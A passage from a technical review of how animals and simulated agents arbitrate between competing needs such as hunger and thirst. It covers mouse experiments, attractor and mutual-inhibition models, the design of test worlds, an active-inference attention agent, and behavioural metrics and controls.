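The lengths of these bouts matched a process in which a bout has a constant 6.1% chance of ending after each choice. Such a process produces bouts that average about 16 choices, though 27% last five choices or fewer and 4% last more than 50. Earlier choices did not significantly affect the length of the next bout.

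Needs only biased the choices. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at each moment by how many more water rewards it collected before it stopped, and did the same for hunger. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice was a better predictor of what it would choose next. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and even when the other need was larger, they generally did so more than 80% of the time.

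The effort of moving between food and water can't directly explain this persistence, since a mouse could switch by licking in the other direction. In a second version of the experiment, the mice moved freely and had to cross the chamber for every portion, even to repeat a choice. They still ate and drank in long bouts and switched unpredictably.

### What the recordings and the stimulation showed

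Richman and colleagues recorded from many brain regions at once in seven mice to find out what made a mouse persist with its choice. They focused on the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was coming. About 20% of the neurons already carried information about the next choice, and the combined activity predicted it with high accuracy. Neurons in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than those in the cortex.

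Two findings count against the idea that this activity is only a memory of the last reward. It predicted the mouse's choice about as well after an unrewarded trial as after a rewarded one. It also became less predictive just before a switch, when it moved towards the midpoint between its food and water patterns, whereas a memory of the last reward should have stayed clear until the mouse received a different one. Small movements of the mouse's face and body also predicted its choice, but less accurately than the neurons did.

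The researchers then created thirst artificially by using ten-second pulses of light to activate neurons that normally respond when body fluids become too concentrated. Some mice that were hungry but not thirsty switched from food to water, and some sated mice started to drink, but the same mouse would respond to one pulse and not to the next. If a mouse switched to water, the preference lasted at least ten seconds after the light went off.

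They also stimulated these neurons while the spouts were out of reach and there was no odour. On average, brain activity moved towards the pattern that preceded water choices, then drifted back slowly. This is good evidence that thirst shifts an internal state and not just the movements of drinking, though each stimulation experiment used only two mice.

### A landscape fitted to the mice

Richman and colleagues explain these results with a landscape on a plane that has three wells, for food, water and everything else. With the signs simplified, its height is

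U = −log(sTΦ_water + sHΦ_food + Φ_other)

Each Φ is a bell curve centred on one well, *T* and *H* are thirst and hunger, and *s* sets their weight relative to all other needs. The state moves down the slope with strength *g* and receives random pushes of strength *n*. When an odour signals a reward, the simulated mouse's action depends on which well the state is in. Each portion of food or water reduces the matching need after a delay, which gradually makes that well shallower.

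The researchers fitted only *s*, *g* and *n*, using the behavioural data. Simulated sessions then reproduced the spread of bout lengths and the weak influence of relative need. When fitted to the behaviour of the seven recorded mice, the model also predicted how brain activity would change around a switch. This is more impressive than the match to behaviour, because the model had not been fitted to brain activity. For the stimulation experiments, however, they had to multiply *g* by 3.3, a value they found by searching for the best match. They report qualitatively similar results without this adjustment.

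The mouse landscape differs from the two-well formula when both needs grow. Doubling hunger and thirst together lowers the food well, the water well and the barrier between them by almost the same amount, so the agent becomes less likely to leave for other activities but no more likely to switch back and forth between food and water.

The barrier in the fitted model is low relative to the noise. With the published settings and equal needs, its height times *g* is about 1.75. The noise term *n*² in Richman and colleagues' formula for the switching rate is about 7.5, so the barrier reduces that rate by only about a fifth. Most of the simulated persistence must come from the time the state takes to wander across a wide landscape. The formula assumes a deep well, as they acknowledge, so it can give only a rough estimate here.

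The wells should depend on what is available as well as on need. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, gave male mice access to a receptive female. Mice that had fasted for 48 hours mated less than fed mice when there was food in the cage, but about as much when there was none. A landscape whose food well depends only on hunger would not reproduce this, because it would hold a starving agent in that well even with nothing to eat. The urgency rules that combine a deficit with a cue could supply the missing term.

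### What this means for Buridan's ass

In the account of Richman and colleagues, the brain of Buridan's ass is already in a food-seeking or water-seeking state before the ass sees the hay and the water. The puzzle assumes instead that the ass compares its hunger with its thirst when it has to choose. Equal needs make the two wells equally deep, but they don't place the brain's state on the ridge between them. If the state does start there, random fluctuations soon push it to one side, and it then moves further down that side.

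The model also predicts that an ass that has to wait may change its mind even if its needs stay the same. The mouse data give some support to this, since the mice switched more often after longer gaps between rewards. The gaps varied because the trials were mixed at random. If the chance of a switch is 6% after a typical wait, the model's formula for balanced needs gives 11% after twice that wait and 36% after ten times that wait. The chance never exceeds 50%.

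The mice were seldom equally hungry and thirsty at the start of a session, but they often became nearly so later and did not get stuck. This resolves the puzzle for mice, at least when both resources are always available.

### Needs that inhibit each other

An agent doesn't need an explicit landscape to have two stable states. It is enough for each need's motivation to suppress the other's. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, studied this in a mathematical model of an animal that walks between food and water. Each motivation grows with its own deficit, decays at a rate *k* and falls in proportion to the other motivation, with strength *i*. Leaving the deficits aside, the gap between the two motivations changes as follows:

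rate of change of the gap = (i − k) × gap

If *k* is 2 and *i* is 3, a small lead grows until one motivation is high and the other is low. If *i* is 1, the lead shrinks, the motivations stay close together and the animal switches often.

Marshall and colleagues varied the walking time and the chance of an interruption, and scored the model animal by the sum of its squared deficits. In every combination, the best settings had mutual inhibition stronger than decay. Settings in this range were within 3% of the best result they found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged more than 12%. The benefit came from switching less often. Their model has no noise, so an animal with exactly equal deficits would be stuck. They therefore had to start it with slightly unequal ones.

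Evidence suggests that real animals have similar wiring. *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* reports that fruit-fly larvae have mutually inhibiting neurons that drive competing responses to a puff of air. Slight changes in feeding shift the balance between these neurons, so the larvae hunch less and turn their heads more. However, hunger here biases a choice between two defensive responses, not between two needs.

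Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, built mutual inhibition into a simulated agent. The agent has two groups of model neurons, one for each need. Each group receives some noise and a signal of how far its need is from the set point. Each group also excites itself and inhibits the other. Additional inhibition grows with the activity of both groups. Both groups steer the agent, and the more active one has more influence.

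Three studies tested the agent in 50 runs each. In the first, the agent needed security, found in one corner, and arousal, found in the centre. It kept to the walls and the home corner and sometimes crossed the middle, as rodents do in an open arena. In the second, it needed water and warmth, and the warm area shrank during the run. The agent followed the edge of the warm area closely and neglected neither need. Its average levels and stability fell as the two resources moved further apart, but the balance between the needs did not change.

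The third study repeated the second but added a burst of inhibition that reset both groups of neurons as soon as the agent had satisfied a need. Without this reset, the winning group could stay active after its need was satisfied, a form of excessive persistence. The agent with the reset kept both needs closer to their set points and scored better on stability.

The direction of this result is believable, but the reported significance (p < 0.001) is overstated. The 100 values that Guerrero Rosado and colleagues compared from each condition were not independent, because they were averages over the same 50 runs in successive time intervals.

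Their stability score also does not reflect how much a need swings around its average. It averages the error before squaring it, so a need that spends half its time at its set point and half at 0.4 below it gets the same penalty, 0.04, as one that stays 0.2 below. Averaging the squared errors would double the penalty for the swinging need. Since long bouts produce larger swings, the score is a poor way to judge how long an agent should persist. The studies also did not test an agent with a threshold rule, so they show that mutual inhibition works and that a reset improves it, but not that it works better than a latch.

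### When random switching helps

Liqun Luo, who led the mouse study, told The Transmitter that switching back and forth ensures that mice meet both needs over time and don't get stuck in indecision. Noise can also compensate for a faulty stopping rule. The persistent forager in the corridor died because its energy never quite reached 100. With a 6% chance of leaving the food at each step, it would have had an 85% chance of setting off before the last safe moment.

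The same noise is harmful once the forager is walking. With a 6% chance of changing its goal at each of the ten steps between food and water, it would complete only 54% of its walks without turning round. At 1% per step, it would complete 90%. The mice did not have this problem, because switching goals in the middle of a wait did not set them back. Their switching rate would therefore be the wrong one to use in a robot that has to travel.

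A better design would allow random switches while the agent is at a resource and suppress them while it travels to one. In the landscape, this means reducing the noise or raising the barrier during travel. The agent should still respond to emergencies, and it can, because a large enough change in need causes a bifurcation that removes the current well at any noise level.

Landscapes also become harder to design as needs are added. On a line with three wells, the ball can't get from the first to the third without passing through the second. An agent might then start to groom whenever it switched from food to water. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues accept this and suggest using such out-of-place behaviour to work out the order of the wells in an animal. Richman and colleagues avoid it by arranging three wells in a triangle. *Dynamical, value-based decision making among N options* (2020) says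 that treating any number of equally valuable options alike is non-trivial, and builds a solution from a tree of two-way choices.

### Could a threshold rule produce the same data?

A latch with fixed thresholds could not easily produce the mouse data, because it would end each bout at about the same point, and the mice's bouts ranged from a few choices to more than 50. But irregular bouts alone are not proof of noise. In the model of Marshall and colleagues, mutual inhibition made the bouts irregular without any randomness.

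A threshold rule with a random element is a much stronger alternative explanation. Suppose an agent has a small chance per second of changing its goal, which is constant while its needs are fixed and rises as the other need grows. The agent would produce the same spread of bout lengths as the mice and would also switch more often after longer waits. Richman and colleagues assume the same constant rates under fixed needs in their formula for the effect of waiting. Random variation in the sensed deficits or in the thresholds could have similar effects. Marshall and colleagues note that even two classic models of eating and drinking with quite different mechanisms were hard to distinguish by behaviour alone.

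The brain recordings support a landscape model because activity drifts towards the midpoint before a switch, which a rule that simply flips from one goal to the other would not explain. Richman and colleagues also simulated an alternative in which the wells were too deep for spontaneous switches and an occasional outside push moved the state across. Their own model matched the recordings and this alternative did not. But Richman and colleagues did not vary the pushes randomly, and they acknowledge that doing so would make the alternative harder to distinguish from their model.

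Alternatively, the brain may accumulate noisy evidence until it is strong enough to justify leaving. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology describes experiments in which mice decided when to leave a virtual patch of water rewards, and attributes their decisions to such a process. This would be a threshold rule, but the evidence would approach the threshold gradually, so it too could produce a drift before each switch. The mice were deciding whether to stay with a single resource, and no one has yet run the same test on animals that are both hungry and thirsty.

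## Designing the test world and its controls

A simulated world lets researchers change one condition at a time, which they can seldom do with mice. But an unsuitable world can make a bad arbitration rule look good. For example, the corridor forager that always serves its larger deficit does much better when the walk is shorter, even if it still starts with 40 units of energy and 42 of water.

| Steps between food and water | Steps per round | Change in each need per round | Outcome |
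|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | survives indefinitely |
| 5 | 12 | −2 | dies at step 222 |
| 10 | 22 | −12 | dies at step 72 |

At a distance of four steps, one bite and one sip per round exactly replace what the agent uses up in that round. A tester who chose this distance, or who chose five steps but stopped the run after 200 steps, would conclude that the rule works.

### What each choice can show

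Running the agent with one need at a time before adding a second helps locate faults. If it starves when hunger is its only need, the fault lies in how it searches or eats, not in arbitration. Two needs are enough to reveal dithering and excessive persistence. A third can reveal further faults, such as the freezing that occurs when an agent adds up the values from separate learners for resources in three different passages. An optional activity can measure the agent's spare time, as grooming and exploring did in Rohlfshagen and Bryson's experiments.

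Depletion rates determine which decision rules the test can distinguish. If two needs drain equally fast, an agent that compares deficits behaves just like one that compares the time left before each need runs out, so the test needs unequal rates to distinguish them.

The rate at which needs grow can also depend on effort. In the simulation by Khan and Cañamero, an agent loses 0.003 units of social contact per step whatever it does, but its energy loss is 0.006 units times its speed. Nallapu and Alexandre make hunger and thirst rise with both time and movement. This is realistic, but it means an agent can live longer by moving less. A tester should therefore record how far each agent travels before attributing a long life to good arbitration.

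The distance between resources determines how much an agent loses by switching goals. Testing several distances is more informative than testing one, because it shows the distance at which a switching rule fails and whether a more persistent agent survives beyond it.

If neglecting any need can kill the agent, lifespan is a fair overall score, although it doesn't show which need the agent neglected. If only a lack of energy kills, as in Khan and Cañamero's world, an agent that never touched another agent could live as long as one that balanced both needs, so the tester has to measure the social need separately. Death also ends the record, so to see how an agent recovers from a severe disturbance, the tester has to disturb a need that can't kill it, as Dulberg and colleagues did when they clamped one level far above its set point.

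Interruptions distinguish a strict latch from a flexible one, provided that all agents face comparable interruptions. If interruptions depend on where the agent goes, an agent that forages more often will have more of them. Rohlfshagen and Bryson avoided this by fixing the number per attempt. Tyrrell's program in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) instead logged every event in a run so that he could repeat the same events with a different selection mechanism.

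Resources that move or run out test whether an agent can abandon a plan that no longer works, but they also test its search and memory. One of Khan and Cañamero's food items lasts 400 steps if an agent eats from it continuously, then takes 4,000 steps to grow back. An agent that starves there may have chosen the right need but gone to an empty site. Repeating the run after telling the agent where the remaining food is would help distinguish a poor choice of need from poor search or memory.

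Richer worlds add more possible explanations for an agent's failures. Nallapu and Alexandre's Minecraft agent has a 120-degree field of view and has to turn towards an object before walking to it. Such a world is good for showing that a whole system works together, but less suitable for comparing arbitration rules, since the agent could miss a meal because of poor vision, poor steering or the wrong choice of need.

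If the agent learns during the test, its score reflects both how fast it learns and how well it finally performs. Tyrrell avoided this by testing only fixed mechanisms. A tester who wants to include learning can report early and late episodes separately, or switch learning off before the final test.

The tester must also decide how accurate the agent's *interoception* (its sensing of its own internal variables) is. A forager with 50 units of energy and 52 of water, whose readings are off by up to three units either way, may switch goals at every step. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) uses a single random term for both variation in an internal variable and errors in estimating it. A test world should model these separately, because fluctuations in the energy level itself can kill an agent by chance, whereas a false reading may only make it leave the food too early. The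 tester can tell which happened by logging both the true level and the reading.

### Checking that the task can be done

Rohlfshagen and Bryson's agents lose 0.1 units of each need per step and gain 1.1 with each bite or sip, so a need stays level if the agent spends 1 step in 11 on it. Meeting two needs takes 2 steps in 11, or about 18% of the agent's time, not counting travel.

To include travel, suppose the agent restores *C* units at each visit and loses *d* units per step. Each visit then lasts it C/d steps, and a full round of the resources has to fit into that time. The share of time that the needs take up is

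Nd/G + Wd/C

where *N* is the number of needs, *G* is the gain from each bite or sip and *W* is the number of walking steps in a round. If a round in Rohlfshagen and Bryson's world involves two walks of 150 steps and each visit restores 110 units, travel adds 27% to the 18%, which leaves 55% of the time free. Their agents with a strict latch 100 units wide and no interruptions actually spent 50% of their time grooming and exploring, so the estimate is close.

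If the needs take up more than 100% of an agent's time even with the longest possible visits, every agent eventually dies, however good its arbitration. If they take up far less than 100% even with very short visits, a dithering agent has time to spare and the test doesn't reveal its fault. A useful world lies between these extremes. In the ten-step corridor, the needs take up 60% of the forager's time if it takes five bites or sips per visit, and 120% if it takes two.

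An agent can still die between visits when this total is well below 100%. Its maximum reserve also has to last through the longest gap between visits to the same resource, and its starting reserve has to last until the first visit.

### Tyrrell's simulated environment

The historical benchmark for comparing selection mechanisms is Tyrrell's simulated environment, a grid of 25 by 25 squares. A small animal has to eat, drink, keep clean, regulate its temperature, avoid predators and other dangers, sleep in its den and mate. It senses its surroundings and internal levels with some error, and about 1% of its actions fail even when it is healthy. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

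Tyrrell first checked that the animal could manage each task. For most tasks, he removed all unrelated causes of damage to its health except old age, and varied how readily the task took control of its behaviour. The animal had to spend at least 10% of its time on food, 15% on water and 33% on sleep. All the survival tasks together required 109% of its time, and it did best if it spent about another 14% on mating.

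If the total is slightly above 100%, the animal can't fully satisfy every need, so its priorities affect its score. It can still survive, because one movement can serve several tasks and partial neglect may only weaken the animal.

He also deliberately damaged a working mechanism by adding random noise to the urgency of each task. He compared the original with ten versions with increasing amounts of noise, using 300 runs for each, and the scores reflected the damage. Any test world would benefit from this check, because a test that can't distinguish a mechanism from a badly damaged copy is unlikely to rank different mechanisms correctly.

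Luck also has a large effect on the score. To have a 95% chance of measuring a mean to within 5%, the number of runs must be about

(1.96 × standard deviation / (0.05 × mean))²

For a mechanism with a mean of 6.44 matings and a standard deviation of 6.42, this comes to about 1,500 runs.

Tyrrell then repeated his comparisons in three altered worlds to check that no mechanism won only because it suited his model of perception, navigation or movement. The table gives the average number of matings for three of the five mechanisms.

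| Mechanism | Standard world | Altered perception | Altered navigation | Altered movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all needs influence the choice of action | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 |
| most urgent need takes control | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 |
| one winner at each level of a hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 |

The first mechanism scored highest in every world, but its lead over the hierarchy in the world with altered perception could easily be due to chance. The other two mechanisms swapped places in the world with altered movement, so a single world would have been a poor basis for ranking them.

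Tuning is another possible source of bias. Tyrrell set the parameters by hand and spent about the same time on each mechanism. But the winning mechanism was his own extension of an earlier design, and a basic version of that design had never scored. He treats a difference in scores only as a sign that there may be a cause worth finding.

Bryson later reported in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that her architecture outperformed this winner in the same environment. She chose the winner for comparison partly because its original author had already built and tuned a version, which reduces the risk of comparing a new design with a weak copy of an old one.

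### An agent that senses its most urgent need best

An agent that can't sense every need accurately has to divide its limited accuracy among them. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that gives the most accuracy to whichever need it estimates to be most urgent.

Their agent uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's predictions and its observations. The agent can't observe its energy level directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible level and updates these probabilities with every reading. It also has a built-in expectation that it will be well fed and watered, and it chooses actions that are likely to make this expectation come true.

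Active inference scores each plan by its *expected free energy* instead of by reward, and lower scores are better. The score is the sum of *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is how far the plan's predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how little the agent could learn about its true condition from those observations. According to the supplement, Grimbly and colleagues switched off the part of the score that rewards gathering information, so their agent judged plans only by how well the predicted observations matched its preferences.

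The agent has four internal channels, each with levels from 0 to 5. A channel's accuracy is the probability that its reading is correct, and a wrong reading is equally likely to be any of the other five levels. The four accuracies add up to 2.60. The *uniform* agent has an accuracy of 0.65 on every channel. The *attentive* agent has 0.90 on the channel for the need it believes is most urgent and 0.567 on each of the others.

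Suppose the agent considers energy levels of 1 and 4 equally likely and then gets a reading of 1. It becomes 98% sure that the level is 1 if the reading's accuracy is 0.90, 90% sure if it is 0.65, and 87% sure if it is 0.567. The attentive agent therefore becomes much more certain about one need and slightly less certain about each of the others.

The test world, AffectWorld, is a 6 × 6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent's energy and water levels start at 5 and fall by one per step, and the agent dies if either reaches 0. A third need, which Grimbly and colleagues call suffocation, worsens on water tiles and recovers elsewhere. Suffocation discourages the agent from staying in the water but can't kill it. The fourth channel is inert and always has the same true value.

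An agent survives an episode if it lasts 60 steps. Grimbly and colleagues used 11 layouts, with 32 random seeds for each layout and agent. Each run had 100 episodes, during which the agent gradually learned what its readings meant. The attentive agent survived 41.4% of episodes and the uniform agent 19.9%.

Some layouts were impossible. In the hardest group, the farther resource is six steps from the start, so an agent that starts with five units and loses one per step dies before reaching it. Every agent scored zero on these layouts. On one easy layout, both agents survived almost every time, and their scores differed by only one percentage point.

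The size of the advantage depends on the mix of layouts. It was 21.5 points over all 11 layouts but 29 points over the five easy ones.

A harsh test world can hide differences between agents. In a further test, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped on it. The attentive agent's lead fell from 34 points at the lowest poisoning rate to 4 points at the highest, where it survived only 8% of episodes.

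### What the controls rule out

Keeping the total at 2.60 rules out the explanation that the attentive agent had more accuracy to use. The control is still weaker than it looks, because the uniform agent puts a quarter of its accuracy into the inert channel. A fixed split that gave the inert channel the permitted minimum of 0.05 could give each real need 0.85. That split would be a fairer baseline and would probably perform better.

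Another control gives the 0.90 to the *least* urgent need. It survived less often than the uniform agent, with a 95% interval of 10.8% to 18.1%, so an uneven split doesn't help by itself on these layouts. But the program assigns the inert channel zero urgency, and suffocation is seldom urgent. The control's average hunger accuracy of 0.586 in the learning tests implies that it attended to hunger about 6% of the time. It therefore mostly tests attending to channels that can't kill the agent, and is weaker evidence about what happens when an agent attends to thirst while hunger is more urgent.

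The inert channel tests whether the selection rule follows need. If it does, the agent should ignore this channel. Once performance had settled, the attentive agent gave it only about 2% of its attention.

A planner with the true model of the environment survived about 66% of episodes, which sets a realistic ceiling. The attentive agent reached about 63% of that ceiling. Even the true model was not enough, perhaps partly because the agents plan only three steps ahead. On a twelfth layout, which Grimbly and colleagues left out of the main comparison, the uniform agent with the true model did badly with three-step plans but survived with four-step plans. The four-step result comes from only one seed.

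Perhaps the most informative control is an agent that always attends to hunger. On the easy layouts, where hunger was usually the dominant need, this control and the attentive agent both survived 83% of episodes. The benefit there came from sensing hunger well, and following changes in urgency added nothing. When Grimbly and colleagues made food and water alternate as the dominant need, the attentive agent outperformed the control by 23.5 points. This is good evidence for moving attention between needs, but only in a world where the most urgent need keeps changing.

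They also varied the accuracy of the attended channel while keeping the total across channels at 2.60. At 0.65, attending to the most urgent need and attending to the least urgent one gave the same result, as expected, because all channels then have the same accuracy. At 0.90, the difference was 44 points. The gradual widening of this gap supports the claim that the allocation causes the benefit.

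A test with different totals is much less convincing. With a total of 4, the uniform agent reads every channel perfectly, while the attentive agent still reads its most urgent need correctly only 90% of the time. Yet the attentive agent won by at least 32 points, which better sensing can't explain. Grimbly and colleagues suggest that the uniform agent commits too strongly to its plans when its accuracy is high. But they note in their supplement that the uniform agent in this test used the original version of the program, so the two agents may have differed in other ways.

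### Does the benefit come from perception or planning?

The accuracy settings affect both how the agent updates its beliefs and how it compares plans. To separate these effects, Grimbly and colleagues first let the agent update its beliefs as usual but made the planner treat every channel as 65% accurate. Survival fell by 20 points, which they describe as about half the benefit.

In the reverse test, only the planner used the uneven accuracies. This agent survived 86.5% of episodes on the five easy layouts, compared with 69.6% for the full attentive agent. The sample was smaller and the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, planning alone seems enough to produce the gain under the standard settings.

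The planner's formula suggests why. If a channel's accuracy is κ, a plan's effect on the predicted readings is only a fraction of its effect on the true level:

κ − (1 − κ)/5

This fraction is 0.88 for an accuracy of 0.90, 0.58 for 0.65 and 0.48 for 0.567. When comparing plans, the attentive agent therefore gives its most urgent need about 1.8 times as much weight as each of its other needs, whereas the uniform agent weights all needs equally. In effect, the accuracy setting also arbitrates between needs. These weights are approximate because the agent has to learn what its readings mean.

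The setting may also make the agent more decisive. *Policy precision* controls how strictly an agent follows its best-scoring plan. The main paper lists a value of 16, but according to the supplement, the experiments used 1. If two plans differ in score by 0.5, an agent chooses the better one 62% of the time with a precision of 1 and almost always with 16. A larger weight on the urgent need widens the differences between plans, so some of the benefit could come from fewer random choices. Raising the uniform agent's policy precision would test this.

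The results also changed when the agent held more firmly to its initial assumptions about what its readings meant. With these assumptions 100 times as strong, the attentive agent survived 90.5% of episodes, but only 2.3% when the planner ignored the uneven accuracies. This again suggests that the benefit depends on planning. The uniform agent never survived, while the agent that attended to its least urgent need survived 49.2% of episodes, so with these settings uneven accuracy helped even when it favored the wrong need. These figures come from three easy layouts with eight seeds each.

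The learning results are similarly hard to attribute to better sensing. After equal numbers of readings, the attentive agent's model of its hunger signal scored 0.63 for accuracy, compared with 0.30 for the uniform agent's model. The model of the agent that attended to its least urgent need scored 0.52, even though that agent's hunger readings were the least accurate of the three. The main paper describes the attentive agent as learning about twice as fast, while the supplement describes a lead already present in the first episode.

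Some of the reported averages are also inconsistent. According to the supplement, leaving out the twelfth layout was conservative because including it would widen the gap between the agents, but the supplement's figures show the gap narrowing from 21.5 to 20 points. Even if the uniform agent had never survived on that layout, its average would have fallen only from 19.9% to 18.2%, but the supplement gives 17.4%. The attentive agent leads in both sets of figures, so these inconsistencies affect the size of the result more than its direction.

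Grimbly and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown one way to prioritize needs and have not ruled out others. They propose a comparison with an agent that changes the importance of its needs without changing how accurately it senses them. Based on the planner's formula, this agent would read every channel with an accuracy of 0.65, but its planner would multiply the most urgent need's part of the score by about 1.5 and the other parts by about 0.8. If it survived as often as the attentive agent, the advantage would come from arbitration and not from sharper sensing.

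## Measuring control and finding the fault

A survival rate like the one Grimbly and colleagues report shows how often an agent dies, but not what it did wrong. To find that out, a tester needs a log of the agent's position, action and current goal at every step, along with the true and sensed level of each need. The table gives seven measures that can be calculated from this log. *T* is the number of steps the agent was alive, and xᵢ is the distance of need *i* from its set point at a given step, in either direction.

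| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| survival | runs in which the agent reaches the last step / all runs | how close the survivors came to dying |
| mean deviation | sum of xᵢ over all needs and steps / *T* | which need is off target, and in which direction |
| worst-served need | the largest average xᵢ of any need | short crises |
| switches per 100 steps | 100 × switches / *T* | whether each switch was worthwhile |
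| mean bout length | steps spent on needs / number of bouts | a mixture of very short and very long bouts |
| consuming ratio | consuming steps / (searching + travelling steps) | whether the agent consumed what it lacked |
| free time | steps spent on non-vital tasks / *T* | reserves that the agent used up to gain the time |

### Measuring how well the needs are met

Dulberg and colleagues tuned their single network using mean deviation, averaged over the second half of each run. This average leaves out early training, when the network overshot its set points, so the overshoot is visible only in a plot of the levels over time.

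Mean deviation also doesn't show how the shortfall is divided between needs or over time. Suppose one agent keeps both of its needs 2 units from their set points, while another keeps one need on target and the other 4 units away. A third spends half its time with deviations of 0 and 4 and the other half with 4 and 0. All three have a mean deviation of 2 units.

| Deviations | Mean deviation | Mean sum of squares | Worst-served need | Average of the larger deviation at each step |
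|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 4) and (4, 0) in turn | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

The worst-served need reveals the second agent's problem but not the third's, because this measure averages each need's deviation over time before comparing the needs. Taking the larger deviation at each step and then averaging reveals both problems. If a deviation of 5 is fatal, the second and third agents are always within one unit of death.

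A large deviation isn't always dangerous. The levels of the latched forager from the corridor, with thresholds of 30 and 60, average about 60 units below their set points, but the agent is safe because neither level falls below 16 in its normal cycle. A tester who cares about safety should therefore also report the smallest number of steps the agent ever had left before a need ran out.

### Measuring switching

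In 100 steps, the latched forager completes two 50-step cycles and switches between food and water 4 times. Suppose another forager switches 25 times over the same number of steps, takes only 3 bites and 3 sips, and spends the rest of its time walking.

| | Latched forager | Dithering forager |
|---|---|---|
| consuming steps | 20 | 6 |
| switches | 4 | 25 |
| mean bout length | 15 steps | 4 steps |
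| consuming ratio | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| free time | 40% | 0% |
| change in each need | 0 | −70 |

If the second forager starts with 100 units of each need, it still has about 30 left after 100 steps. A 100-step test would record both foragers as survivors, although the second would die at around step 143 if it continued at the same rate.

These figures depend on how the tester counts. If free time counts as a goal of its own, the latched forager makes 6 switches per 100 steps instead of 4. The tester also has to decide whether an agent that stops eating for one step and then resumes has had one bout or two. The end of the test can cut bouts short, especially long ones, so it is best to report how many were unfinished. It is also best to show the full spread of bout lengths, because an agent that alternates between bouts of 1 and 29 steps has the same mean as the latched forager.

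The consuming ratio compares consummatory with appetitive behaviour, and Rohlfshagen and Bryson likewise judge efficiency by the balance between the two. Their agents spent about as long eating and drinking without a latch as with one. But if all the uncounted steps were searching or walking, the ratio rose from 0.22 without a latch to at least 0.66 with a strict latch 100 units wide. The ratio depends on distance, so it can only compare agents in the same world. It is also perfect for a forager that stays at the food and eats until it dies of thirst.

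Free time matters because the low-priority tasks are often the reason someone built the agent, as Rohlfshagen and Bryson point out. But an agent that starts with full reserves can neglect its needs for most of a short test and still appear efficient. Comparing its reserves at the start and end of the test reveals this. The tester should also check whether the free time comes in stretches long enough to be useful.

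### Showing that a need causes the behaviour

A forager could alternate between food and water every 25 steps by following a timer, without sensing either need. Its log would look much like the latched forager's, with low water before almost every trip to the pool, so the log alone can't show that thirst causes the trips.

The tester can check this by copying the complete state of the agent and its world several times and changing only the agent's water level. For example, each copy might start in cell 5 with 50 units of energy, no current commitment, and 20, 40, 60 or 80 units of water. If thirst matters, the share of copies that head for the pool should fall as the water level rises. The timer forager would behave the same way at every level. The tester does the same with energy, then varies both needs together to see whether the effect of one depends on the other.

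A tester can tell whether a fault lies in the agent's interoception by changing the true water level and the sensed level separately. The tester must also keep any latch in the same position across copies, so that only the water level differs.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend identical copies as the baseline for any claim about what changed an agent. They note that two copies with the same input may act differently, so the tester has to compare repeated runs. If the tester is measuring learning, the copies must also share the training procedure's running statistics and its store of past experience.

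A need can affect behaviour in one test and appear to have no effect in another. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats to press a lever for a flavoured carbohydrate solution while the rats had free access to water. They then made some of the rats thirsty and tested them without any reward. Thirst increased lever pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When the reward returned, thirsty rats with and without that experience pressed more than rats that were not thirsty, so thirst had been effective in both groups. Lopez and Paredes-Olay conclude that a rat has to learn what an outcome is worth in a new state before that state can affect its actions.

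Each group had only seven rats, but a second experiment with two levers and two solutions supported the same conclusion. A learning agent that has never drunk with its water below 20 may have a similar gap, so setting its water to 10 might change nothing or produce arbitrary behaviour. The tester should stay within the range of levels the agent experienced in training, or let it consume the resource at the new level before the test.

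### Making a resource useless

An agent may go to the pool because it expects the water to help, which is *goal-directed* control, or because going there has worked before, which is *habitual* control. Only goal-directed control depends on the outcome's current value. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from either kind of control or both, which makes the source hard to infer from behaviour alone.

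The standard way to tell goal-directed control from habit is *outcome devaluation*, in which the experimenter makes the outcome worthless after training and then checks whether the agent still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test without any food, the first group pressed less than the control group. The aversions were similarly strong in both groups, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

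Withholding the food during the test is essential. If the rats received the spoiled food after each press, they could learn to stop pressing, and the test would no longer show what they knew beforehand.

With an artificial agent, the tester can make each sip restore nothing, let the agent discover this away from the corridor, and then return it to the corridor with learning switched off. The agent must have some memory or input that can carry what it discovered into the test. If the tester switches off learning before the agent encounters the useless water, its continued trips to the pool show only that it had no chance to learn of the change.

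Another way to devalue water is to fill the agent's water need just before the test. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* warns that feeding an animal its reward doesn't separate the loss of that reward's value from general satiety. Offering a choice between two resources helps, because general satiety should reduce both responses. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* uses this design with rats and summarizes the result as an index:

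(valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued)

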